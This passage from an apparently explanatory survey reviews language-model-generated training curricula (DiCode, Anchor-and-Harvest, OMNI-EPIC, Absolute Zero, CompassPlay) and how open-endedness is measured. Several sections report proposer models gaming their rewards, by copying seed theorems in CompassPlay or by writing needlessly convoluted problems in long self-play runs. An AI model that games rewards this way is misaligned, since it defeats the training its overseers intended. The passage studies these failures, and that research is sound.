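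The learner scored 32.2%, compared with 26.4% for the same learner after equally long training in the ordinary game alone. When the first four generated levels were used throughout, the score was 29.9%. So 3.5 points of the gain came from having generated levels, and 2.3 from updating them based on the learner's results. Crafter's score is a kind of geometric mean, so raising a rare achievement from 0% to 5% increases it much more than raising a common one from 80% to 85%. The average reward, which counts every achievement equally, was 12.6 with or without updates and 12.1 without generated levels. EnvGen therefore helped mainly with rare achievements such as iron tools.

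*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang et al., 2024) trained a four-legged robot to cross obstacle courses. GPT-4o wrote each course as a short program that set the height of the ground at every point and the positions of eight goals. In each of five rounds, eight copies of the robot's policy trained separately, each on its own set of courses. The system tested all eight on every course written so far and kept the best policy. GPT-4o then received that policy's training courses and success rates, and wrote variations on those courses.

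On 20 kinds of test course that GPT-4o had not seen, the final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than a policy trained on courses designed by people. It did almost as well as a policy trained directly on the test courses, and its skills carried over to a real robot. A full run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost around $15 in GPT-4o fees. The policy trained on human-designed courses learned faster at first but then levelled off, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the small number of distinct courses. A version that always asked GPT-4o for harder courses, without showing it any results, also did worse than the full system. *FCTS* (2026) extends this approach by generating new terrain from the places where a policy fails.

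### One round of Dreaming in Code

Dreaming in Code, or DiCode, applies the idea to Craftax, the nine-floor successor to Crafter. Mitsides and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its proposer is Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model with 235 billion parameters. PPO trains the learner, a policy that starts with random weights and has a memory of recent observations. The archive starts with four hand-written levels, one each for collecting coal, defeating a zombie, making a wooden pickaxe, and eating, drinking and sleeping.

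Each round of generation and training has five steps.

1. Choose a parent. A level in the archive qualifies if the learner succeeds on it at least half the time and succeeds less than a quarter of the time on every level already developed from it. The system draws one of these at random, weighted by the learnability score p(1 − p). A level with a success rate of 50% is therefore almost three times as likely to be drawn as one with 90%.
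2. Describe a new level. The proposer receives the parent's description, the learner's results on it, the learner's success rates in the real game, and a long account of the game's rules. Its instructions are to find a bottleneck in the real game, make one main change to the parent, and use the starting state to skip skills the learner already has.
3. Write the code. A second call turns the description into a Python program. The program can place blocks and enemies, equip the player, and change 12 numbers such as how much damage enemies do. Its goal is a list of achievements from the game.
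4. Test the code. The learner plays the level briefly, and the system discards any program that crashes. About 60% pass. Mitsides and colleagues found that repairing the others was not worth the computation, so the system requests 12 levels to get 10 and fills any shortfall from the archive.
5. Train. The learner always spends 20% of its practice in the real game. When new levels are ready, 53% goes to them and 27% to levels from the archive. In other rounds, the archive gets the whole 80%.

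Each level is a program, so the learner gets a new map every episode. The rule for choosing parents also stops the proposer from endlessly varying one successful level, because a level no longer qualifies as a parent once the learner succeeds at one of its offspring a quarter of the time.

For example, one line of levels includes level 112, in which the player had to make iron armour and go down to the dungeon on floor 1. The player started with enough iron and coal, next to a crafting table and a furnace, and the way down was open. Once the learner was good at this, the proposer wrote level 143, in which the player had to find the iron and coal and place the table and furnace itself. In level 287, the player also had to kill eight monsters before the way down opened. In level 532, the player started in the dungeon and had to enter the gnomish mines on floor 2 and defeat a gnome warrior.

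DiCode defines its goals as conditions in the game's own code, so it avoids many of the false verdicts that affected OMNI-EPIC. Its levels can still differ from their descriptions. Level 532 is supposed to require an iron sword, but its coded goal is only to enter the mines and defeat a warrior, so a player with a stone sword can pass. The code for level 287 marks the table and furnace as already placed, although the player has to place both. The learner probably earned nothing for placing them, because DiCode gives no reward for achievements marked as complete at the start. The short test run catches neither mistake.

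### Why the learner needs a bonus for the goal

A generated level keeps the real game's rewards, so the learner can earn points by eating, drinking and collecting wood, whatever the level is meant to teach. Mitsides and colleagues explain that without an extra incentive, the learner collects these easy rewards and ignores the level's goal. The episode also ends when the learner reaches the goal, so succeeding early could leave it with fewer points.

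This wastes a level and can also mislead the proposer. If the learner never tries to reach the mines, its success rate there is zero, just as it would be if the mines were too hard. The proposer can't distinguish the two cases, so it may make the next level easier when the learner only needed an incentive to go there.

DiCode therefore pays a bonus when the learner reaches the goal:

Bₜ = max(d, 2Rₜ₋₁)

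Rₜ₋₁ is the learner's average return in the real game during the previous round, and d is a fixed minimum. If that average is 20 points, the bonus is at least 40. The bonus grows as the learner improves, so the goal remains worth more than the easy rewards. The reasoning is convincing, but none of the published ablations removes the bonus, so its effect on the final score is unknown.

### Results after two billion steps

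Mitsides and colleagues trained eight learners with DiCode for two billion steps each, including steps in generated levels, and tested them on 1,024 new maps of the real game. The average return was 48.55, about 17% higher than the 41.59 achieved by the best method they compared it with.

Most of DiCode's advantage came from equipment and from what the learner could do with it. Its learners made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best other method, and entered the gnomish mines in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and a gnome archer in 11%, while the other methods scored 0% on both.

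Ordinary training with no curriculum scored 41.59. The three automatic curricula in the comparison, one of them based on the learnability score, did no better. But they could only choose among random maps, which determine where things are, not what the player carries or how strong the enemies are. A beginner in the gnomish mines needs armour far more than a better layout. The comparison therefore shows the value of controlling the starting state and the rules, but it can't show whether this requires a language model.

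DiCode also takes longer to run, at about 32 hours on matched hardware compared with 9 for ordinary training. Recompiling the simulator for new level code took 14 of the 32 hours. Waiting for the language model took only 2, because the learner trained on existing levels while the proposer wrote new ones.

### Reshaping the world and using the results

The ablations come closer to separating the proposer's contributions. Each variant had five runs. The last column gives the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average.

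| Version | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full DiCode, 235-billion-parameter proposer | 48.55 | 0.49 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 | 0.41 |
| 80-billion-parameter proposer | 45.88 | 0.40 |
| 30-billion-parameter proposer | 44.38 | 0.66 |
| Proposer chooses goals but can't change the world | 42.82 | 0.39 |
| Proposer gets no parent level and no results | 41.12 | 0.77 |

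When the proposer could only choose goals, most of the benefit disappeared, even though the learner still received the bonus. Telling a learner to defeat a gnome warrior helps little if the learner dies on the way to the mines. Starting it near the mines with a sword gives it a chance to practise the fight.

Choosing parents at random lowered average performance by only about two points, but success against the gnome warrior fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, and against the archer from 11.2% to 0.1%. The choice of parent mattered mainly for late skills, which depend on building on the right earlier level.

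The last row shows the open-loop version, in which the proposer wrote levels from the game's rules alone. It did no better than ordinary training, whereas in EnvGen, levels that never changed still gave more than half of the benefit. The difference is probably related to the games' sizes. Four levels can cover much of Crafter's short technology tree, but most of Craftax is out of reach for a beginner, and a proposer without results has no information about which part the learner is ready for.

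The open-loop version was also a weak baseline. Its prompt told the model to pick a skill at random from anywhere in the game, so a learner that could barely make a pickaxe might get a level on one of the deepest floors. It also removed both the parent levels and the learner's results, so the effects of losing each can't be separated. The comparison shows that scattered levels don't help in Craftax. As with Voyager, nobody has tested whether live feedback beats a good plan written in advance.

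### A curriculum made of rules

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well a curriculum could work without a language model. It kept DiCode's learner and replaced the proposer with rules.

The rule-based system starts from a list of 147 practice tasks, covering the game's crafting recipes, entry to each floor, and the remaining achievements. It sets up tasks using the learner's earlier progress, a method called the "harvest". At the end of each training session, it records which floor the learner was on, how many monsters the learner had killed there, and what the learner was carrying. It later gives these possessions to a player on a new map of the same floor. The "anchor" is the unmodified game, which nominally gets 20% of practice, as in DiCode. Reaching a task's goal earns a fixed bonus of 20 points.

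For some tasks, the system also weakens enemies and slows hunger and thirst. It removes this help in small steps once the learner succeeds about 85% of the time, and restores some of it if the success rate falls below 40%.

Up to 15 tasks are in use at once. Tasks that have never been in use take priority, and the system draws the rest by rank and by how long they have gone unused. The ranking score for most tasks is

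s = p(1 − p) · Σ v(1 − q)

where p is the learner's success rate on the practice task. The sum covers the target achievement and everything that depends on it, v is what each achievement is worth in points, and q is how often the learner manages it in the real game. Entering the gnomish mines is worth 3 points, for example, but its score also counts the enemies there and the floors below. This resembles the downstream potential that Pappalardo and colleagues calculated from a language model's judgements. Here people wrote the map of connections, using the game's recipes, its floors and their knowledge of its code.

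The main caveat to "no language model" is that someone had to supply that engine knowledge, working out which achievements depend on which and writing the rules for setting up each task.

The table compares the results after about two billion steps. Zhu and colleagues report the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs differ, while Mitsides and colleagues report the standard error. The table shows standard errors for both, calculated for Zhu and colleagues by dividing their standard deviations by the square root of the number of runs.

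| Curriculum | Runs | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCode, 235-billion-parameter proposer | 8 | 48.55 | 0.49 |
| DiCode, 80-billion-parameter proposer | 5 | 45.88 | 0.40 |
| Anchor-and-Harvest, main runs | 3 | 46.70 | 0.33 |
| Anchor-and-Harvest, additional runs | 3 | 46.08 | 0.71 |
| No curriculum, run by Zhu and colleagues | 3 | 41.91 | 0.58 |

The rules did about as well as DiCode with the 80-billion-parameter model. Their three primary runs scored 0.8 points higher and their additional runs 0.2 points higher. These differences are too small to rank the two methods, especially since the papers may have used different versions of Craftax and tested their learners differently. Both sets of runs scored about two points lower than DiCode with the largest model. Zhu and colleagues chose which runs to call primary while revising the paper, so a fair comparison has to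 include the additional runs.

The learners in the main runs defeated a gnome warrior in 20% of episodes, more than DiCode's reported 15%. In the three additional runs, the rates were 0%, 25% and 2%. Results vary so much that three runs give little evidence of how reliably a curriculum teaches a late skill.

It is also unclear which rules were responsible for the result. The average return was 46.10 without the gradual change in difficulty, 46.42 without the harvested progress, and 45.14 without either. Of the three runs without either, one was excellent, but in the other two the agent hardly ever won a fight in the mines. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms make success more consistent, but say three runs per version are too few to be sure.

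No learner in these experiments descended far in Craftax, and few reached even floor 3. The nine most valuable achievements, worth 8 points each, are all on the deepest floors, and neither the rule-based learners nor those without a curriculum ever unlocked one. DiCode's score of 48.55 is about 21% of the possible 226 points.

### A prerequisite rule that locked 27 of 67 targets

Anchor-and-Harvest grew out of a failed attempt to improve DiCode. Zhu and colleagues ran DiCode with a much smaller proposer of 14 billion parameters and added a set of rules to keep its levels sensible. One rule allowed an achievement as a target only if the learner had at some point achieved each of its direct prerequisites at least 30% of the time. Another rejected levels that started the player on a floor it had not properly earned.

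Together, the two reasonable-looking rules kept the learner from practising what it most needed. The gnome warrior, the gnome archer and everything deeper could become targets only after the learner reached a 30% success rate at entering the mines. In the first five runs that Zhu and colleagues examined, that rate never rose above 20%, so 27 of the game's 67 achievements could never become targets, however ready the learner was to practise them. The rule about starting floors also kept the learner from starting in the mines. In one run, none of the 25 levels involving a gnome warrior started on floor 2 or deeper, compared with 32 of 33 in a matching run without that rule.

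The average return gave no sign of this. The table shows final averages over three runs each, with success rates in per cent.

| Rules added to DiCode with the small proposer | Return | Enter mines | Defeat warrior | Defeat archer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| All | 44.6 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| All except the starting-floor rule | 46.6 | 22.3 | 18.3 | 9.8 |
| All, with a corrected prerequisite map | 46.5 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 12.7 |
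| All, with a shuffled prerequisite map | 47.0 | 26.4 | 21.8 | 14.6 |

With all the rules in place, learners almost stopped defeating warriors and archers, yet their return was slightly higher than with no rules. Each of these achievements is worth 3 points. Including the drop in a fourth mine skill, eating a bat, the lost successes come to about 1.4 points per episode. That loss is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and small gains on easier achievements offset it, so the average return alone would have made the rules seem harmless.

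Loosening either rule brought the late skills back in all three runs. When only the starting-floor rule was removed, the gnome warrior still could not be a target, but the learner met warriors in levels about entering the mines.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where Zhu and colleagues replaced 79 of the 94 connections in the prerequisite map with random ones and the learners did at least as well as with the corrected map. The random connections probably did little harm because they gave many late achievements prerequisites that the learner had already met, which made those achievements available for practice. Pappalardo and colleagues also found that a shuffled map kept some of its benefit, although their map only adjusted how much practice each goal received. Zhu and colleagues' original map was largely accurate, and using it as a strict gate caused the damage.

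Some caution is warranted because there were few runs, Zhu and colleagues chose the four mine skills after looking at the results, and the corrected map came with another change to the set-up. But the lock follows from the rule and the measured success rates, so it doesn't depend on a statistical comparison.

DiCode's rules can have a milder effect of the same kind. Only levels with a success rate of at least 50% can become parents. In these runs, 58% of the levels that the learner passed on first training later qualified as parents, compared with 7.5% of those it failed. A level that comes slightly too early is therefore unlikely to become a parent. Anchor-and-Harvest still has prerequisite rules, but with much lower thresholds. The learner needs a success rate of only 10% on required equipment, and once it reaches a floor in 1% of episodes, it can practice entering the next.

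### What the language model adds

The largest gain in these experiments came from letting the learner practise late skills before it could reliably reach them. Both curricula did this by changing where the player starts, what it carries and how dangerous the world is. A language model can choose these settings, but Anchor-and-Harvest shows that rules can choose them too and produce most of the improvement. Compared with ordinary training in each paper, DiCode gained 7.0 points and the main rule-based runs gained 4.8.

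In the best available comparison, DiCode and Anchor-and-Harvest were tested on the same maps. A collaborator of Zhu and colleagues reran DiCode with the 235-billion-parameter model and got returns of 46.7, 50.9 and 48.6. Anchor-and-Harvest scored 46.9, 47.3 and 46.1 in the matching test. DiCode averaged two points higher, but with only three runs each, the gap could be chance. DiCode's returns also varied more, and its weakest run defeated a gnome warrior in only 0.1% of episodes.

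Mitsides and colleagues' strongest evidence for the language model is that larger models did better with the same prompts and settings. Zhu and colleagues' results complicate this, because their 14-billion-parameter proposer, with adjusted rules for choosing targets, reached returns between 46.5 and 47.0, above the published figure for the 80-billion-parameter model. Larger models may do better partly because they choose better what to practise next, and a simple program can also improve that choice.

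The amount of human work is harder to compare. The prompts for DiCode's proposer contain Craftax's achievements, the properties of every enemy, the rules of the game and much of its code, so the proposer doesn't discover how the game works. Someone also had to build the commands it uses to edit the world. The proposer saves people the work of turning those rules into particular levels, and it needs few examples to do this. When Mitsides and colleagues simplified the four starting levels so that they no longer demonstrated any changes to the world, the average return over three runs was still 47.3. Zhu and colleagues had to write out the dependencies and set-up rules themselves, and their system would need new ones for another game. DiCode should therefore be easier to move to a new game, but neither group has tested its system outside Craftax.

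Training for longer without a curriculum is a serious alternative to both methods. Zhu and colleagues cite a public result for the same type of learner, trained this way, that works out to about 46.6 points after four billion steps. At the speed Mitsides and colleagues measured for ordinary training, that would take about 18 hours, a little over half as long as a DiCode run. The software and the tests differ, and we can't tell from an average score whether that learner could defeat a gnome warrior. Still, a builder with a fast simulator should try the longer run first.

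Neither paper includes an experiment that draws levels at random from DiCode's own editing commands, which would best isolate the language model's contribution. This experiment would place the player on a random floor with random equipment and a random nearby goal, while keeping the bonus, the archive and the real game's 20% share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work. They did not test their rules against a selector that had the same help with starting states but chose tasks uniformly.

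## Telling whether the loop still produces new skills, and what stopped it

DiCode's learners clearly had more to learn, because the deep floors of Craftax remained unsolved. An open-ended loop has no final level to measure progress against. Its archive can keep growing with tasks that differ only in wording or that the learner never manages, so a builder needs a measure that rises only when the learner gains a new skill.

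### Counting environments that were new and later solved

ANNECS stands for the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. Wang and colleagues, who introduced it with Enhanced POET, count an environment if it is neither too easy nor too hard at its creation for the agents trained so far, including those in the archive, and some agent later solves it. These conditions exclude impossible environments and those that existing agents can already solve, which aren't meaningfully new.

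Faldor and colleagues added a third condition for OMNI-EPIC. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, counts an environment only if a language model also judges it interesting compared with the tasks the system has already solved.

Suppose a loop creates six environments, and an environment is "neither too easy nor too hard" if the best existing policy succeeds in 10% to 90% of attempts. The figures are invented.

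| New environment | Best existing policy | Solved later | Judged interesting | ANNECS | ANNECS-OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bridge | 95% | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge with gaps | 40% | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| The same bridge, repainted | 60% | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge with moving segments | 20% | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Bridge with 5 m gaps | 0% | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Ball past a goalkeeper | 15% | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
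| Total | | | | 3 | 2 |

The repainted bridge is a realistic case. Faldor and colleagues note that a policy trained with certain colours may do badly in an environment that differs only in its colours. The robot would then need more practice, and ANNECS would rise, although few people would call the result a new skill.

Both counts lag behind the loop because they include an environment only once an agent has solved it. A flat stretch at the end of a curve may just mean that the learner is still working on recent tasks. The counts also never fall, so they don't show whether an agent has lost old skills. OMNI-EPIC keeps a separate policy for each task, but a loop that trains one policy on everything can lose old skills while its ANNECS keeps rising. Its builder therefore has to retest old tasks. A faulty success check also inflates the counts when it passes a failed attempt.

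### Measuring variety

Cell coverage measures how varied the tasks are, not whether the learner can do them. Faldor and colleagues turned each task's description and code into an embedding and compressed it to two coordinates. They divided the resulting plane into a 50 by 50 grid and counted the cells that contained at least one task. Ten versions of a ball-kicking task might share two cells, while three separate tasks involving a bridge, a staircase and a restaurant would probably fill three.

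A run of 200 tasks can fill at most 8% of the grid's 2,500 cells, so the grid cannot fill up. But its axes and edges depend on all the tasks in the comparison, including those from rival methods, so coverage figures from different papers are not comparable. The measure also depends on the tasks' text, so two tasks can be far apart on the grid even if they require the same movements from the robot.

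### What an observer could predict

Neither measure tests directly for open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it, which requires the output to be both novel and learnable to an observer. A builder could run such a test on an archive. An observer, which might be a person or a prediction program, studies the first 50 or the first 100 tasks and then predicts features of later ones, such as which objects they involve. The prediction errors might look like this (the numbers are invented):

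| History studied | Error on task 120 | Error on task 160 | Error on task 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 tasks | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First 100 tasks | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Errors rise from left to right in each row, so later tasks are harder to predict from the same history. This is novelty. Errors decrease from top to bottom in each column, so studying more history makes the same task easier to predict. This is learnability. If the proposer began to repeat itself, errors would level off along each row. If it produced unrelated tasks at random, more history would not help, and the two rows would be the same.

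The definition requires this pattern to continue forever, which no experiment can show. Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition up to some time horizon. A claim that a real loop is open-ended should include that horizon.

The result also depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. Similarly, someone who has read a Minecraft guide would find little surprising in Voyager's route from wood to a diamond tool. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix its measure of error before it knows anything about the system. Otherwise the observer could choose a measure that makes almost anything look open-ended.

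### What OMNI-EPIC's curves show

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions. One had no task archive. The other kept the archive but dropped the request for interesting tasks and the filter that checks whether generated tasks are interesting.

They measured cell coverage in three long runs of each version, without real training. The full system covered more cells, including on coarser grids. They report the difference as statistically significant (p < 0.05) on a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the rankings of the runs. But if the versions didn't differ, all three runs of the full system would still outrank the other three in one of 20 equally likely arrangements, so the exact test can't give a value below 0.05, even one-sided. The reported figure must come from an approximation or a different way of counting the data. The consistent results across grid sizes are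 better evidence. In the shorter runs with real training, the differences in coverage were not always significant.

Faldor and colleagues measured ANNECS-OMNI in five runs of each version, with real training. The full system's count kept rising and was significantly higher than the others'. They conclude that the system continued to create new and interesting tasks without stagnating "for as long as we could afford to run it", and call this a new high point for the field.

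The runs were short, at about 25 tasks each, or roughly a day of training. The original POET and Enhanced POET had similar ANNECS curves at first, and the original levelled off only after about 20,000 iterations. This suggests that a rising count over 25 tasks predicts little, since it could come from a system that will run for years or from one that will stall at task 40.

The share of attempted tasks that the robot learned fell as the runs went on, which may be an early sign of trouble. Faldor and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks were getting harder, as they should in a good curriculum. But the share would also fall if the tasks were getting harder faster than the robot was improving, and if it kept falling, the number of learned tasks would eventually level off.

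The interest condition is partly circular. Claude 3 Opus proposed the tasks, GPT-4o removed the uninteresting ones, and a language model then judged whether the remaining tasks were interesting for the measure. Every task that the full system learned passed, so its ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI curves were identical and the extra condition added no information about that system. The version without interest prompts was at a disadvantage because its tasks also had to be judged interesting, which its prompts had not required.

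Using models from two companies reduces the risk that a model simply approves of its own ideas. The models may still share blind spots, and models' interest ratings have tracked people's ratings poorly on problems that models wrote. The 50 people in OMNI-EPIC's user study judged whether the robot had succeeded, not whether the task was interesting. The best evidence against pure circularity is that the full system also beat both reduced versions on plain ANNECS, which doesn't use the verdict on interest. A blind test in which people compare late tasks with early ones would also be useful.

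### When the proposals repeat

If the count stalls, the proposer may be repeating tasks. The code that Faldor and colleagues print for their main example run includes two nearly identical consecutive tasks. In both, the robot must push a 2 m cube weighing 5 kg into a circle with a radius of 3 m, on a flat area 50 m square. In the later version, the area is called an arena and the robot starts at a random point. If this version was a revision of a failed task, the loop was working as intended. If the robot learned both, the count would rise by two for essentially one skill. The later version also has a mistake in the reward for pushing the cube towards the circle. It is based on the robot's own distance from the circle, so the robot can earn this reward without moving the cube.

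Repetition can be much worse when the proposer is also being trained. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a proposer that writes theorems for a learner to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proposer receives a theorem that the learner has already proved, called the seed, and writes a new one. Its reward is higher if training on the new proof would push the learner's weights in the same direction as training on the seed's proof. Copying the seed is the easiest way to achieve this, and by iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies.

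Two statements counted as near-copies if their Jaccard similarity J was above 0.8. J is the number of distinct words and symbols the statements share divided by the number that appear in either. If each statement has 20 and they share 18, J is 18/22, or 0.82. In a separate audit that ignored the names of theorems and variables, 77.5% of the new theorems were identical to their seeds. Multiplying the reward by 1 − J kept near-copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty had also almost stopped copying by iteration 40, so the copying came from the reward rather than an unavoidable habit of the model.

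*R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways self-play, where a proposer and a learner train together, can look more varied than it is. If the system compares a task only with others in the same batch, it can cycle through the same kinds of task from one round to the next. If it compares only wording, it misses questions that require the same reasoning in different words.

The second problem complicates a more encouraging result. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) measured variety with the Vendi Score, roughly the number of distinct items in a set. It is calculated from the similarity between every pair of items:

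VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of items. A set of 300 problems made up of 100 unrelated ones, each repeated three times, would score 100. A sample of 300 problems from self-play scored 244, compared with 178 for 300 problems from an existing training dataset. Self-play therefore doesn't always make the output more uniform. But the similarities came from single words and pairs of words, so the score can't rule out the same reasoning under new wording.

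Sometimes the proposer repeats itself because it has no record of what it already suggested. In tests with StarCraft battles, Pantè and colleagues found that their small video-language model kept choosing tasks from the previous few steps when they gave it no history or only the latest task. Giving it the full list of past tasks solved the problem. OMNI-EPIC also generated similar tasks again when Faldor and colleagues hid the failures from its proposer. The robot learned 7 tasks in that run, compared with 16 in the main example.

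A builder can therefore start by giving the proposer the full history. If the proposer still repeats tasks, the builder can run the archived policies on the new tasks without further training. If a policy already succeeds on a new task, that task is a repeat, however it is described. This test can miss repeats like the repainted bridge, but it doesn't rely on a language model's judgment.

### When the proposer has the wrong picture of the world

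A proposer can also keep suggesting new tasks that don't suit the game. Pantè and colleagues let their proposer choose the difficulty level. When they trained new policies on three battles, level 5 was clearly harder than level 7, probably because the game's designers had tuned the levels for human players. A proposer that moved from level 5 to level 7 to challenge the learner would have made the task easier.

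A builder can detect this problem by changing the world and checking whether the proposals change too. In a crafting game, the builder could require stone for a table, or swap the names of two materials, and let the proposer see the learner's results. A proposer that uses those results should soon adjust, while one that relies on remembered game guides will keep assigning tasks that suit the original rules. ADAM tested its Minecraft agent with altered recipes, but the published experiments on Voyager, OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and DiCode include no such test of the proposer. It is therefore largely unknown how well these systems would work in a game that nobody has written about.

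The proposer can also gather its own information. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), it explores the environment for a limited number of steps before proposing a task, so each task builds on something it has seen there as well as on training text about similar environments. The learner then attempts the task eight times, and the proposer's reward depends on how many attempts succeed.

### When the learner cannot keep up

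In loops that train a game-playing policy, proposing a task takes almost no time compared with practising it. Pantè and colleagues' model took about 4 minutes to choose the next battle, and the learner then trained for 6 to 18 hours, depending on the software. A builder could generate ten proposals and discard nine in about 40 minutes, or 11% of the shorter training time. With these training times, or with OMNI-EPIC's hour per task, a faster language model would hardly shorten the run.

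The balance is different when the learner is a language model and each task is a short problem. *CompassPlay* reports that a typical step of training on programming tasks took 163 seconds. Estimating the difficulty of the proposed tasks and calculating their rewards took 72 seconds, and updating the model's weights took 14. Most of the rest went on generating tasks and solutions. Measuring success rates takes a long time here because the learner has to attempt each proposed task several times to show whether it is worth practising.

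To test whether the learner is the bottleneck, a builder can return to failed tasks and change only the learner, by training it for longer, enlarging its network or starting from another policy. In Faldor and colleagues' comparison of starting policies, robots that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63.2% of tasks across five runs, compared with 36.8% for robots that started with a new policy. The confidence intervals overlap, but the large gap suggests that many tasks a new policy failed were possible with a better start.

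If more training doesn't help, the proposed tasks may be too hard. When Faldor and colleagues removed the instructions about learnability from OMNI-EPIC's prompt, the robot learned none of the resulting tasks. But they also added a request for rich environments with many different objects, so the extra complexity may explain some of the failures.

### When the simulator has nothing more to offer

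A loop can also stop producing new skills because its world has no more to learn. Researchers can test this by enlarging the world while keeping the proposer and the learner the same. If the count of learned skills starts to rise again, the world was the limit.

The change from the original POET to Enhanced POET, which had richer terrain, comes closest to this experiment. Enhanced POET also had a new measure of novelty and a better rule for moving walkers between courses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of terrain. Limited terrain is still a plausible explanation for why the original stalled.

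A curve can slow before the world runs out of new challenges. Enhanced POET's count rose more slowly after about 30,000 iterations, but Wang and colleagues found that this was because the walkers needed longer to master harder courses. They also found that new solvable courses kept appearing, so the world was not exhausted. In Craftax, DiCode's learners did stop, but they left the deep floors untouched, which rules out exhaustion as the cause.

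OMNI-EPIC has not run long enough to exhaust PyBullet, its physics simulator. A robot that can't grip might run out of useful skills to learn well before the proposer runs out of new scenery, so enlarging the world may mean giving the robot more actions as well as more places to go.

### Training the proposer on the learner's results

The proposers in Voyager, OMNI and DiCode read the learner's results, but their own weights never change. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the proposer too, using one language model as both proposer and learner. As proposer, the model sees some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different, then writes a short Python program and an input. A computer runs the program twice to confirm that it works and gives the same output each time. As learner, the model then has to predict the output, find an input that leads to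 a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system started from a single program that returns its input.

The learner earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on p̂, the share of the learner's attempts at the task that succeed:

r = 0 if p̂ = 0 or p̂ = 1, and r = 1 − p̂ otherwise

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the learner solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, it compares with the learnability score as follows:

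| Successes in 8 attempts | Proposer's reward | p̂(1 − p̂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Chance softens this preference, because a very hard task often produces no successes and therefore no reward. If the true success rate is p and the learner makes n attempts, the expected reward is

E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is highest at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)). That is about 26% for eight attempts but only 6% for 64. Measuring success more precisely would therefore push the proposer towards harder tasks, a side effect that the learnability score doesn't have.

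The models improved on tests they had not been trained for. A 7-billion-parameter programming model raised its average score across coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Little of this seems to depend on training the proposer. Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation on a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model that originally averaged 39.8. The full system raised the average to 46.8. When they trained the model only as a learner and just prompted it for tasks, it still reached 45.4, about four-fifths of the full gain. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the score more, to 43.8.

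*CompassPlay* repeats the comparison with a similar programming model and different tests. It also tries the reward based on training directions, this time comparing each proposed task's direction with the average direction from 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The scores are percentages.

| What the proposer earns a reward for | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | – | 46.6 | 40.5 |
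| Nothing | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in *Absolute Zero* | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Matching the training direction | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The difficulty reward improved coding scores by 1.9 points and did not improve mathematics scores, though the version without a reward was run only once. Two equally difficult tasks can teach very different things, and the direction reward is meant to distinguish them by estimating how much practising one task would help with others. Pappalardo and colleagues also tried to capture this effect with their map of connections.

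Runs with the direction reward used 95 GPU-hours on average, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. At an equal 69 GPU-hours, the direction reward's lead shrank to about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. It also needed reference problems from outside the loop. Those were mathematics problems, so the gain in mathematics partly reflects a target that the other proposers did not have.

Measuring the benefit of practice directly takes even more compute. *CompassPlay* includes a reconstruction of SOAR, a method that trains copies of the learner on groups of proposed tasks and rewards the proposer for their improvement. Each step required 16 small training runs. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours and left the model worse at coding than before. The experiment was run only once, and the reconstruction differed from the original method in five ways, so the result is better evidence of how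 much compute SOAR needs than of how well it can work.

### Plateaus, collapse and the longest runs

Training the proposer has not removed the plateaus. In *Absolute Zero*, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps on tests similar to its practice tasks, while the larger models continued to improve. Because one model plays both roles, the result doesn't show whether the small learner or the small proposer caused the plateau. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to agents that search for information, most of the improvement came early, and results after the second round depended on model size. *R-Diverse* reports that such training may collapse after early gains. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats stability as the main finding of research on self-play. It also cites evidence that long conversations between language models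 drift towards the same few patterns, whatever the topic.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plateaus occur because, over long runs, the proposer learns to exploit its reward by writing artificially complex problems that do not help the learner. A reward of 1 − p̂ encourages this because a needlessly convoluted problem lowers the success rate as effectively as one that requires a new idea.

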